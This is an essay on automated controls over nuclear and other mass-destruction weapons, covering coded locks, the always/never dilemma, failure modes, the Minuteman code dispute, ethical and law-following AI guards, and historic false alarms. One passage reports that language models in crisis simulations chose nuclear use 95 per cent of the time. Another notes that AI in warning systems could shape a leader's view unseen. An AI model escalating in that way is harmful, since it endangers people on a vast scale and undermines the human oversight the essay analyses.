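# Failure modes of automated controls over weapons of mass destruction

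## Automated controls over weapons of mass destruction and the ways they fail

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The list goes back to 1948, when a United Nations commission defined them as atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons of comparable destructive power. The UN General Assembly still used the 1948 definition in a 1993 resolution.

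An automated control is a lock, screen or software guard that permits or blocks a step towards using a weapon of mass destruction without a person deciding each case. Examples include a coded switch inside a warhead, a program that compares orders for synthetic DNA with a list of dangerous sequences, and a filter that stops an AI model from answering a question about nerve agents. Governments and companies install these controls because they do not want the outcome to depend on whoever is near the weapon or in the laboratory. But the controls can also fail. The wrong person can take over a control, false information can trigger it, its rightful owner can use it against others, and it can block someone who is entitled to proceed.

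### Three adversaries, four kinds of control

How well a control works depends first on whom it has to stop. An outsider, such as a terrorist group, has no authorized access to a weapon and must steal or make one. An insider already has access and training. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes two kinds of rogue officer: one who deliberately bypasses the chain of command, and one who is about to be overrun by enemy troops and fires without asking because he would otherwise lose the weapons. The third adversary is a leader who is legally allowed to order the use of the weapons and so doesn't need to steal or evade anything. The historian Wellerstein (2016), in *The President and the Bomb*, worries more about a president with bad ideas and a few advisers who share them than about the madman people tend to picture. That case is harder because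 the order wouldn't look obviously insane to the people receiving it.

The controls come in four kinds. Locks on finished weapons include the permissive action link, which keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Rules on who may order use are procedures that people follow, though machines check parts of them; the most common is the two-person rule, under which no one can take a given step alone. Screens on materials and knowledge apply earlier, to people who do not yet have a weapon, and often exempt vetted users. Stockpile monitoring uses seals, sensors and inventories to show whether anything has moved or changed. *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, gives guidance for nuclear plants. In the United States, the Department of Energy's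 *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order to its own staff and contractors, requires checks that nobody has altered the use-control devices.

Strictly speaking only the locks and the screens act by themselves. They still depend on the rules, because somebody has to decide whose code the lock will accept. Set against the three adversaries, the four kinds come out roughly like this:

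| Control | Outsider | Insider | Leader with legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on a finished weapon | Yes; its main purpose | Yes, while the insider lacks the code | No |
| Rule on who may order use | No; a thief needs no order | Yes, if a second person must take part | Only if the rule requires someone else's consent |
| Screen on materials and knowledge | Often | Partly; the insider may hold an exemption | Rarely; a state can supply itself |
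| Monitoring of a stockpile | Reveals a theft, which others must then stop | Reveals a diversion, if the insider does not run the monitors | Little, unless outsiders do the monitoring |

The public record on automated controls is richest for nuclear and biological weapons. The nuclear record is mostly American. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, notes that the United States has released more doctrine, testimony and declassified documents than any other nuclear power, though much of its procedure remains secret. Biological screening is documented because private companies do much of it and outside researchers can test it and publish their results. Much less is available on chemical and radiological weapons. An older United Nations account of disarmament talks describes radiological weapons as not known to exist. If so, there are no weapons to lock, and the controls that matter are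 those on radioactive sources in hospitals, factories and nuclear plants.

### Authority and ability

The last column of the table is nearly empty because a lock that stops a thief does not stop the person who issues its codes.

In *Pressing the Button*, a comparison of how nuclear states would order a launch, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) write that "authority is not the same thing as ability." Authority is legal or political, while ability is physical and military. In most nuclear states, and perhaps all, the people with authority rank far above those who physically control the weapons. Two types of code connect them. An authentication code proves that the person giving the order has the legal right to give it, and an enabling code unlocks the missile or the warhead. Without the enabling code, a crew may have complete physical control of a weapon and still be unable to use it. The two-person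 rule also limits ability, by ensuring that a single officer holds only part of what a launch requires.

Locks and codes move the ability to launch up the chain of command to whoever has the authority to order it. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* counts this as a virtue of the American system because it keeps both ability and authority out of military hands. This guards against an officer acting without authorisation, but it offers no protection if the danger is the president. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, describes the American safeguards as concentrating on unauthorised use before the president has authorised anything. The political scientist Vipin Narang put it more bluntly in an interview with Saunders, a fellow scholar, saying that the president alone can order a launch and no one can legally stop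 it.

The Department of Energy's definition of "deliberate unauthorized use" has the same gap. It covers theft and detonations that the national command authorities have not authorised, but not a reckless but properly transmitted order from those authorities. An engineer working to this definition would have no reason to design against such an order.

### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise, so adding more locks does not solve the problem. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. People inside the American programme call it the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters.

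The dilemma arises because measures that ensure a response to an attack can weaken those that prevent unwanted use, and vice versa. In Arceneaux's examples, a leader who gives local commanders the ability to fire in advance gets a faster response, but has fewer checks to stop an angry or mistaken officer from launching. Heavy central oversight makes unwanted use less likely, but it slows the response, and an enemy may prevent any response by striking the leadership first. States differ mainly in when they hand over the ability to fire. Under what Arceneaux calls delegative control, crews hold usable weapons even in peacetime, though they lack the authority to fire them. Under conditional control the handover comes early in a crisis, and under assertive control it comes late. He rates assertive control the least likely to produce an accidental or unauthorised launch, but it leaves a force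 that may not survive to retaliate.

Automation can serve either goal. A coded lock serves "never", while a "dead hand", a system that would launch missiles even after the leaders had died, serves "always". Lewis and Tertrais treat the dead hand as the extreme result of preferring "always". Wellerstein notes that military commanders have at times resisted codes and similar devices for fear that they would make retaliation look less certain. How much the two goals conflict is debatable. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries see states that require a collective decision as less credible than states that leave it to one person, so at least some caution at the top may do little to weaken credibility. The Department of Energy's order still requires staff to check whether a control that helps one goal harms another, and to record the trade-off.

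### Four failures of one imagined lock

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes an AI that would lock a gun whenever firing it would be wrong. This is a convenient model of a lock that does more than compare codes. The program reasons in formal logic and must establish what the person holding the gun intends and whether ethics forbids the act. In the first of two simulations, it proved in under a second, on a laptop, that the attacker's gun had to lock. In the second, it took three seconds to prove that a gun aimed at the attacker must stay usable. That proof relied on the doctrine of double effect, which allows an unavoidable harm when the person intends only the good result and does not use the harm as the means to it. Bringsjord and his colleagues admit that both simulations are simple.

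Suppose a government fits a lock of this sort to a nuclear warhead. The lock opens only if its program confirms that the order comes from the lawful authority and that the sensors show the attack the order responds to.

Capture occurs when an illegitimate party, or an official exceeding lawful power, gains the ability to command, alter or disable the control. For example, a defence minister who stages a coup could take over the office that sets whose orders a weapon's lock accepts. The lock would still function correctly, but it would accept the minister's orders.

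In spoofing, the lock's rightful operators still control it, but false inputs cause it to open when it should not. The lock receives a forged order and sensor readings of an attack that is not happening, and it opens because both pass its checks.

Misuse occurs when those who rightfully hold the control use it to threaten, watch or disable others. It can happen without an intruder or a false signal. For example, suppose the government has fitted the same lock to an ally's warheads and, during a trade dispute, tells the ally that it could switch them all off.

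Lockout occurs when a control blocks a legitimate user or a lawful act. For example, if an attack kills the president and the lock has no record of the lawful successor, it stays shut even when she gives a valid order.

These categories overlap because lockout is a result, while the other three are causes. A spoofed signal or a captured lock can produce a lockout. The nearest official term, the Department of Energy's "denial of authorized use", is narrower. It covers only unauthorised acts that stop a weapon from working when properly ordered, and nobody in the example of the successor did anything unauthorised.

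Fixing one failure can also make another more likely, as the gun proposal shows. Bringsjord and colleagues answer the objection that hackers would remove the AI by suggesting that designers could build the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can change. That would make capture harder, but it would also make lockout more likely, because nobody could correct a mistaken rule once the weapon was in service. They answer the objection that outlaw manufacturers would sell guns without any AI by suggesting that guardian AIs could watch for armed men through sensors across a whole city. That might work, but whoever ran the network could misuse it to watch everybody else. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that the hacking problem needs longer discussion.

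### Malfunction and fail-safe design

All of this differs from a lock that breaks because a wire corrodes. The nuclear field has long distinguished accidents from deliberate acts. Jalouneix (2017), following the glossaries of the International Atomic Energy Agency, uses "safety" for measures against accidents and "security" for measures against theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), a classification by Microsoft staff, draws a similar line for software. Intentional failures are caused by an active adversary, while unintentional ones occur when a system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. The successor's lockout fits this description of an unintentional failure, unlike the corroded wire, because the program followed its rules and the rules made no provision for her.

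This distinction matters because engineers can estimate the probability of accidents. The Department of Defense requires that, before a warhead receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident, such as a fire or a plane crash. These limits apply to hazards such as lightning, but not to a person who holds the codes, because that person's involvement is not a random event.

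The main remedy for accidents is fail-safe design, in which a fault leads to the less dangerous outcome. American warheads use two kinds of part for this. A stronglink is a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the firing system and lets it through only on receiving one particular signal pattern. A weaklink is a part the weapon needs in order to detonate, designed to fail at lower levels of heat or shock than the stronglink can withstand. A fierce enough fire therefore disables the weapon before the stronglink fails. Each firing set also has two independent stronglinks, so that if one is flawed, the other still works. Designers try to avoid common-mode failures, in which a single fault defeats several supposedly separate safeguards.

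Someone still has to decide which outcome is less dangerous. For a warhead in a burning aircraft, the obvious choice is that it should not detonate. The gun lock in the first simulation is fail-safe in the same sense, because the gun stays locked if the program cannot prove that an exception applies. But if the program cannot work out a police officer's case in time, the officer is locked out of the gun, which could be fatal.

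### Human in, on and out of the loop

Automated controls vary in how much they do by themselves. A person is in the loop when nothing happens until that person authorises it. A person is on the loop when the machine will act unless that person stops it. A person is out of the loop when the machine acts alone.

American warheads require human action for some controls and automate others. According to the Department of Defense, the weapon does not store the signal that expresses human intent, so a person has to enter it. Some weapons also carry a command disablement system, which a person must start and which makes the warhead inoperable without violence. Some have an active protection system that senses tampering and destroys critical parts with no human involvement. Automating disablement but not the intent to use the weapon is sensible if the worst result of a false alarm is a ruined warhead,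 though a commander who needed that warhead would consider the result a lockout.

If the imagined lock opened ten minutes after any order passed its checks, and a duty officer could stop it during that time, a person would be on the loop. Real systems can have more safeguards than their reputations suggest. Perimetr, a Russian launch system that people often confuse with the dead hand, does nothing until someone switches it on, and Lewis and Tertrais report that even then a person is still involved in the decision.

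A person in the loop may still contribute very little. In his survey *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, which grows worse under stress and time pressure. His concern extends beyond the launch order to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack, support the decision and transmit the order. It also includes the ordinary sensors and intelligence systems around NC3. AI in those surrounding systems could shape a leader's understanding of a crisis without the leader knowing, so the leader could control the launch order but not oversee much of the evidence behind it.

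## The case for locks and guards that act by themselves

People who favour automatic controls think that humans are the part of the system most likely to fail. An enemy can bribe a guard, threaten his family or show him a forged order. A commander can become unstable while his subordinates still obey him. A lock responds to the same code the same way, whoever enters it and whatever pressure they are under.

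American history gives some grounds for distrusting human control of nuclear weapons. Horace Wade, an Air Force general, recalled worrying that his superior, Thomas Power, was not stable. Power then ran the Strategic Air Command and could have launched its nuclear forces. In *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, Elliott (2005) reviewed the American safeguards and judged the human factor to be perhaps their weakest link.

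Most lapses were more mundane. Blair (2015), a former launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based intercontinental missile, writes that crews used to sleep on duty, although the two-person rule required them to watch each other, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this. He also cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The list mixes equipment failures with security lapses and deliberate rule-breaking, so it doesn't measure how often people failed, but it does suggest that rule-breaking continued after the Cold War.

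The argument for locks is strongest when the threat is coercion. A crew that does not have the code cannot be bribed or forced to reveal it. A forged order may fool the crew and still fail, because it lacks the code that the weapon requires. The lock also protects the crew, because attackers have less to gain from targeting them.

### Coded locks and the weapons in Europe

The earliest American bombs were fairly safe in storage because they were incomplete. According to Elliott, crews kept the fissile material, which sustains the nuclear reaction, in a separate capsule and inserted it during the flight. Since 1957 the United States has built its weapons whole and sealed, so anyone who takes one has a complete weapon.

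Many of these weapons went to allied bases in Europe. At one airfield, inspectors found an allied pilot in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons. A lone American sentry, eighteen years old and armed with a carbine, stood on the tarmac to represent United States control. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the country had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of a briefing on declassified papers. Elliott concludes that the first reason for installing permissive action links was to stop an ally, rather than an enemy, from using the bomb.

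Officials disagreed about how much a lock would achieve. According to OpEdNews, Stern believed it would secure American custody and control. His colleague Pender pointed out that a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon, though it would probably remove the main motive for doing so. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the existing arrangements were satisfactory.

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains President Kennedy's decision and the memorandum behind it, by his science adviser Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of technical difficulty: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirement that the United States keep control, prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle, and keep a weapon useless to a group or foreign power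 that had seized it by force. He thought existing measures already dealt at least partly with the deranged person. No lock then available could fully deal with a seizure, and he wanted research into weapons that would destroy themselves if somebody tried to get past the lock.

He gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest would put locks on the warheads of Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert, for about $3 million. The broadest would cover every weapon sent to NATO commands, including those of American forces, for about $23 million, and would be completed in August 1964. Kennedy chose the broadest, which extended the locks to American officers' weapons even though the argument for locks had begun with distrust of allies.

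Wiesner also reassured those worried about readiness. Commanders could hold the combination at any level they chose and, if necessary, release it to the American custodian in the field, making the weapons as ready as they had been before. This was sensible, but it meant that the weapons could lose their protection even with every lock in place and working.

### What each feature protects against

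The first electromechanical locks, in the early 1960s, used a four-digit code. Elliott says their design was based on the assumption that the weapon would stay in fairly safe hands, so they mainly guarded against an officer acting without orders. Engineers then lengthened the codes and limited wrong attempts, which protects against a thief with time to guess.

In the 1980s, a single lock became able to accept several codes, so headquarters could release one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. A training code let crews practise without arming anything. The newer locks could also disable the warhead violently, and designers placed them deep inside the weapon under a tamper-resistant skin. If somebody pierces the skin, the lock may disable or destroy the weapon. These features address the problem of forcible seizure, which Wiesner could not solve in 1962, because a skilled group that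 steals a weapon may end up with a ruined one. The government has not released details of how the locks disable the weapon.

Environmental sensors keep a weapon from arming fully until they detect the motion of its expected flight, such as a missile's acceleration and deceleration or a bomb's fall from a given height. They protect against a detonation on the ground or in storage, and against a thief who has the warhead without the missile or aircraft that carries it. They offer little protection if somebody launches the weapon by mistake, because the flight then looks normal.

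Permissive action links also protect a weapon for less of its life than is commonly assumed. Blair, Philippe and Weiner explain in *Right of Launch* (2020) that the links keep warheads safe in storage and transit. Technicians unlock the links on warheads for silo and submarine missiles before mounting them. After that, security depends on launch codes, safes and crew procedures.

Neither Elliott nor Blair describes a case where a coded lock stopped someone, so the argument for the locks rests more on their design than on a record of foiled thefts. This gap doesn't weaken the argument much, because a deterred theft leaves no record. A more serious problem, which Elliott raises, is that the US government felt freer to station weapons abroad once it could keep control by withholding the codes. Locks that made each weapon safer may therefore have encouraged it to build and disperse more weapons.

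### The dispute over eight zeros

Minuteman crews worked with a different kind of lock, a panel in the underground launch centre that had to send a missile an enabling code before the missile would accept a launch command. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) claims that the Strategic Air Command had set this code to eight zeros, so every crew knew it. When Blair was a launch officer, crews had a checklist item to confirm that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. He thought the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might delay an authorised one. Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary in the 1960s and believed he had personally arranged for these locks, said he was shocked and outraged when Blair told him.

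After the story spread in the press, the House Armed Services Committee asked the military about it. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, the military also said that a launch takes two separate processes and that, after the missile is unlocked, two launch centres must command it to fire, with codes that neither centre stores.

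Blair's 2015 rejoinder cites the Air Force's own documents. A technical manual in force in 1973 listed eight zeros as the panel's normal setting. That alone proves little, because the panel could have stayed at zeros until the crew dialled in the real code. But Blair found no step for entering a code in the launch checklist, and says that such a step first appeared in the manual of March 1978. He also quotes the Strategic Air Command's declassified history of 1977, which describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it to crews only with a launch order. The crews must therefore have had the code before then.

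Blair has a much stronger argument on the point that matters for safety. Before 1977, the crews already had the code that was supposed to be kept from them, whatever its digits were. The requirement for a second launch centre was a real safeguard, but it relied on other people. Blair accuses the Air Force of describing the later procedure to Congress as if it had applied throughout the 1970s.

Blair's account is weaker on two other points. Nextgov reports his charge that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive, but the directive covered weapons sent to NATO, not missiles in American silos. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials were still putting off a decision on Minuteman in August 1963. Blair's claim that the command put readiness above all also rests largely on his own testimony. It is plausible, since Wiesner had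 already had to promise that commanders could return to the old state of readiness, and Blair (2014) describes the need for usable weapons overriding safety across the arsenal. But none of the passages he quotes gives the command's reason for leaving the code with the crews.

The reason for the change in 1977 is better documented. Blair had been pressing the Air Force to activate the locks to guard against terrorists. The Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, who would serve more often and so need to sleep on shift. The two-person rule no longer held when one person was asleep, so the command needed a lock to compensate. This is a clear example of a machine replacing human vigilance, and it probably made the missiles safer, since crews had already been sleeping on shift.

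The Air Force now takes pride in the codes. In F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, an officer praises the system's redundancies and claims that it has no single point of failure. But the earlier period weakens the case for automatic control. For years the panel applied the same rule every time, as defenders of automatic control would want, but every crew could satisfy that rule. The people who set a lock decide how strict it is, and operators who fear being unable to fire have a standing reason to set it loosely.

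### A lock that judges the act

A coded lock opens for anyone with the right code, whatever they intend to do. Bringsjord and colleagues propose an AI that would lock a gun based on the user's purpose. They imagine it stopping the gunman who attacked a shop in El Paso. The AI would lock his rifle in the car park, having ruled out self-defence and concluded that any killing would be wrong, but would let police officers fire their guns when they arrived.

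The AI distinguishes the officers from the attacker by the doctrine of double effect. In the version that Bringsjord and colleagues use, an act that does harm is permissible only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net good exceeds some positive threshold, written γ (gamma).
3. The person intends the good effects and does not intend any of the bad ones.
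4. The bad effects are not the means of producing the good ones.
5. The person would rather be in a different situation and not have to act, so the act is unavoidable.

The program needs a statement of why killing is wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues use the idea that killing an innocent person prevents that person from reaching any remaining goal. They define prevention in formal logic. One person prevents another from reaching a goal if he knows what the other wants and intends to do, knows that his own act will block it, and performs the act. A theorem prover derived both simulated verdicts from these premises, locking the attacker's gun but not the gun of an officer who killed him to save four others.

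Both proofs were quick, but the prover started from premises about what each person knew and wanted. A real guard would have to find these things out, and neither simulation tests whether a machine could. Bringsjord and colleagues also say that the fifth condition is hard to formalise because it concerns what the person would prefer if circumstances were different, and they leave that for future work.

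### From a gun to a warhead

The paper is about guns. Bringsjord and colleagues also suggest an AI that shuts down a drunk driver's car, but they do not discuss weapons of mass destruction. They close by asking why engineers do not build ethical AI to guard dangerous artefacts in general, which invites comparison with such weapons.

There would still be time for a three-second proof. Blair and colleagues estimate that a land-based missile crew needs two to seven minutes to arm, target and fire.

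Intention is much harder to check. A man carrying a rifle across a car park reveals a good deal about his plans, but a president who orders a strike from a helicopter reveals only who he is. An officer in the Pentagon reads out a sequence of letters, the president gives the reply printed on a card, and the officer accepts a match as proof of his identity. The exchange does not test his reasons. A guard that tested them would have to infer them from what he says and from what his advisers and intelligence services have told him, and a leader with bad reasons can usually claim to have better ones.

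Weighing good against harm is also a different kind of problem for a nuclear strike than in the simulation, where one attacker dies and four officers live. Before a nuclear strike, the guard would have to estimate whether the strike would end the war or widen it. Experts disagree on that question, there is almost no data on it, and nobody knows what value γ should take.

The rule against using harm as a means might allow a strike on a missile base that also killed people nearby, but it would forbid a strike on a city meant to break the enemy's will, because the deaths would be the means. Some strategies of deterrence rest on the threat to destroy cities, and an adversary who knew about the guard would know that the threat was empty. A government that relies on the threat would therefore be unlikely to install the guard, even though some readers will think the guard should block such strikes.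 The first simulation's default raises a similar difficulty. A warhead that stays locked unless the program can prove an exception might stay locked during a real attack, when the evidence is most confused.

The largest difference is that Kennedy could order locks for the generals' weapons because the generals worked for him, whereas an ethical lock on the president would need someone able to impose it on the president and keep it there. Bruce Blair spent decades arguing for better locks, but in *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) he instead proposed removing first use and launch on warning of an attack from the president's options and reorganising the chain of command. These reforms would limit what a president can order without requiring anyone to know what the president is thinking.

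Automatic locks and guards are harder to apply to chemical and biological weapons. A flask of nerve agent or a vial of virus has no firing circuit to block, so a guard would have to act earlier, on the materials, equipment or knowledge needed to make them.

An ordinary coded lock already works against a thief without any moral reasoning. The proposed ethical program adds something only when the user is authorised and the act is wrong. If that user is a head of state, this is also the case in which the program's premises are hardest to establish.

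### Ethics fixed in hardware

The hacking objection is also different for a warhead. Bringsjord and colleagues would answer it with hardware that cannot be altered. Nuclear designers have done something similar by burying the lock inside the weapon under a protective skin, so the physical half of the idea is realistic.

Engineers replaced the four-digit locks of the 1960s with locks that had longer codes, a limit on attempts and a means of disablement. Making the first version permanent would have preserved its weaknesses. The codes have to change too. Blair and colleagues explain that once a president has released unlock codes for possible further strikes, the weapons stay open to unauthorised launch until new codes arrive, which often takes a full day at a missile base and can take weeks for a submarine.

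An ethical rule is even more likely to need correction. Engineers could make the mechanism permanent and leave the rule adjustable, but then whoever is allowed to adjust the rule controls the weapon. Hardware also protects only the program, so an intact program would still reach the wrong answer if it received a false report of an attack.

### Law in place of ethics

Much of the difficulty comes from asking a machine to apply a moral theory that somebody has to choose. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different standard, which is that designers should build AI agents to obey human laws. It defines these agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies the standard to the state, arguing that before a government entrusts agents with its power,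 it should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. An earlier online essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following agent as one that complies with a defined set of human laws as though they applied to it as they do to a person, whether or not the person it works for wants it to. The set need not include every law.

Bringsjord and colleagues considered law but preferred ethics. Their framework treats legal duties as the weakest kind of moral duty and can handle both with the same logic, so a version confined to law is possible. They also wanted an AI that would behave well where local laws depart widely from standard Western ethics. That concern is fair in a tyranny, where the ruler writes the laws. In a constitutional state, law has the advantage because it comes from a public process and courts can settle what it means, whereas an unelected engineer would pick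 the moral theory.

Law-following AI would offer only limited protection against a president who orders a reckless strike. If Narang is right that no one can legally stop a president's launch order, an agent that obeys the law has no ground to refuse a reckless one. It could refuse an illegal order, such as an attack aimed at civilians as such, provided that the law was clear enough to apply within minutes. The approach is better suited to biological weapons, because a treaty bans them outright. An agent whose set of laws included the ban could refuse to help a minister plan their production without weighing the consequences.

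The proposal is also at an early stage, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines its technical feasibility and its legal basis, in which agents bear legal duties without the full rights of persons. In a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, one reader objected that an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances. That holds only if those humans are decent, which a rogue leader is not. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on such questions, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises their discussions without claiming a consensus.

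A gun lock stops a person from acting, but a law-following AI agent only refuses to act itself, so a leader can give the job to somebody else. As long as human crews launch the missiles, such an agent adds no protection at the final step. It would matter more if governments gave agents the work that officers and officials do now, because some of those people would have refused an illegal order, and an agent built simply to obey would carry it out.

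## The case for keeping people in the decision

Officers and officials can refuse an order because it is illegal. They can also refuse to act because they don't believe a warning, and this is the strongest argument for keeping a person in the decision. A program checks its inputs against conditions its designers chose in advance, so it can reject the kinds of false warning they foresaw, probably faster than a person would. But a false warning of a kind nobody foresaw may meet every condition, and the program will then proceed. A person can still ask questions that are not in any procedure, such as why an enemy would attack today or why it would send so few missiles.

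Machine learning programs pick up patterns from data, which makes them less dependent on written rules. But AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train them on. A policy article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, says that people generally cannot follow how an advanced machine learning system reaches a conclusion. An officer who doubts a colleague's report can ask what it is based on, but may get no useful answer if he asks the program the same question. The article also argues that nuclear decisions call for wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people who feel no horror at nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make them.

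AI Frontiers reports that when researchers at King's College London had language models play out international crises, the models turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. This is a reason not to put a language model in charge of such weapons, though AI Frontiers says it is unlikely that any government would. Past false alarms, when people had to decide whether to trust a machine's warning, provide better evidence on human judgement.

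### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had picked up echoes from the moon. In the popular account, given in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, an officer named Slemon asked the intelligence chief of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not bomb their own leader. The story is a good example of a question no program would have asked, but it is weakly sourced. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) draws on declassified documents and mentions only that people quickly understood the report to be false.

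The warning of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. Displays at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack, whose pattern Wright describes as unmistakable in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015). NORAD had been testing a computer with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had somehow got into the live displays. *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter, explains that the system passed such warnings to other command centres automatically, as designed. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles after six minutes, and leaders decided against retaliation.

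*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified this attack as real, because a realistic exercise supplies all the data a real attack would. This conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. The satellites had picked up nothing, so a program that read their data directly could have detected the same mismatch that people did.

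People did less well during the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres messages giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, partly to show that the line was working. A chip costing less than fifty cents apparently began putting 2s in place of zeros, although Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that NORAD could not reproduce the failure in tests. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events almost minute by minute. At about 2.25 on the morning of 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed two hundred. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board and start their engines. A minute later, NORAD gave the all-clear because no sensor had detected anything, and the display emptied. Then it showed 2,020 land-based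 missiles. A display at the Pentagon showed different numbers, and at one point listed 220 missiles as already landed.

NORAD judged the information false at 2.40. Nine minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer still escalated to a threat assessment conference, a call that can include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and that sets off measures to protect the forces. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alarm lasted thirty-three minutes, although the officers had direct data from satellites and radars showing no attack. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers came back, almost identical according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again, and took thirteen minutes to stand down after the conference call ended.

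The false alarm of 3 June 1980 may also be the origin of a famous story about 1979. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when the aide called again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, but the 2023 reconstruction links it to the June alarm, which better matches the time of night.

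Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step, and the fact that no bomber took off in June supports his claim. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He argued that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a political crisis, could have made officers more nervous. The procedures assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and no checklist let the officers simply distrust the display. In *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, their inquiry for the Senate, Hart and Goldwater seem to have doubted that any checklist could cover every case, and put more faith in balancing checklists with sound judgement. But the officers on duty already had some freedom to use their judgement, and still took half an hour to do so.

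The best-known false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet computer reported that satellites had detected several missiles rising from the United States. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes why the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. His crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Americans would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and that the satellite system was too new to trust. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

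Petrov judged well, but the evidence does not show that he alone prevented a war. The alarm had already gone up the chain automatically, and several command centres above his would have assessed it. In peacetime, Soviet equipment also could not carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command. Even then, the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The higher levels had caught a similar mistake in January 1978, when a commander showing off a radar to a party official ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated attack from China reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

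On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway, larger than any previously launched from the same site. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear command terminal during the incident. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin a day after the incident. Podvig's account does not identify who recognised the rocket as harmless, or how.

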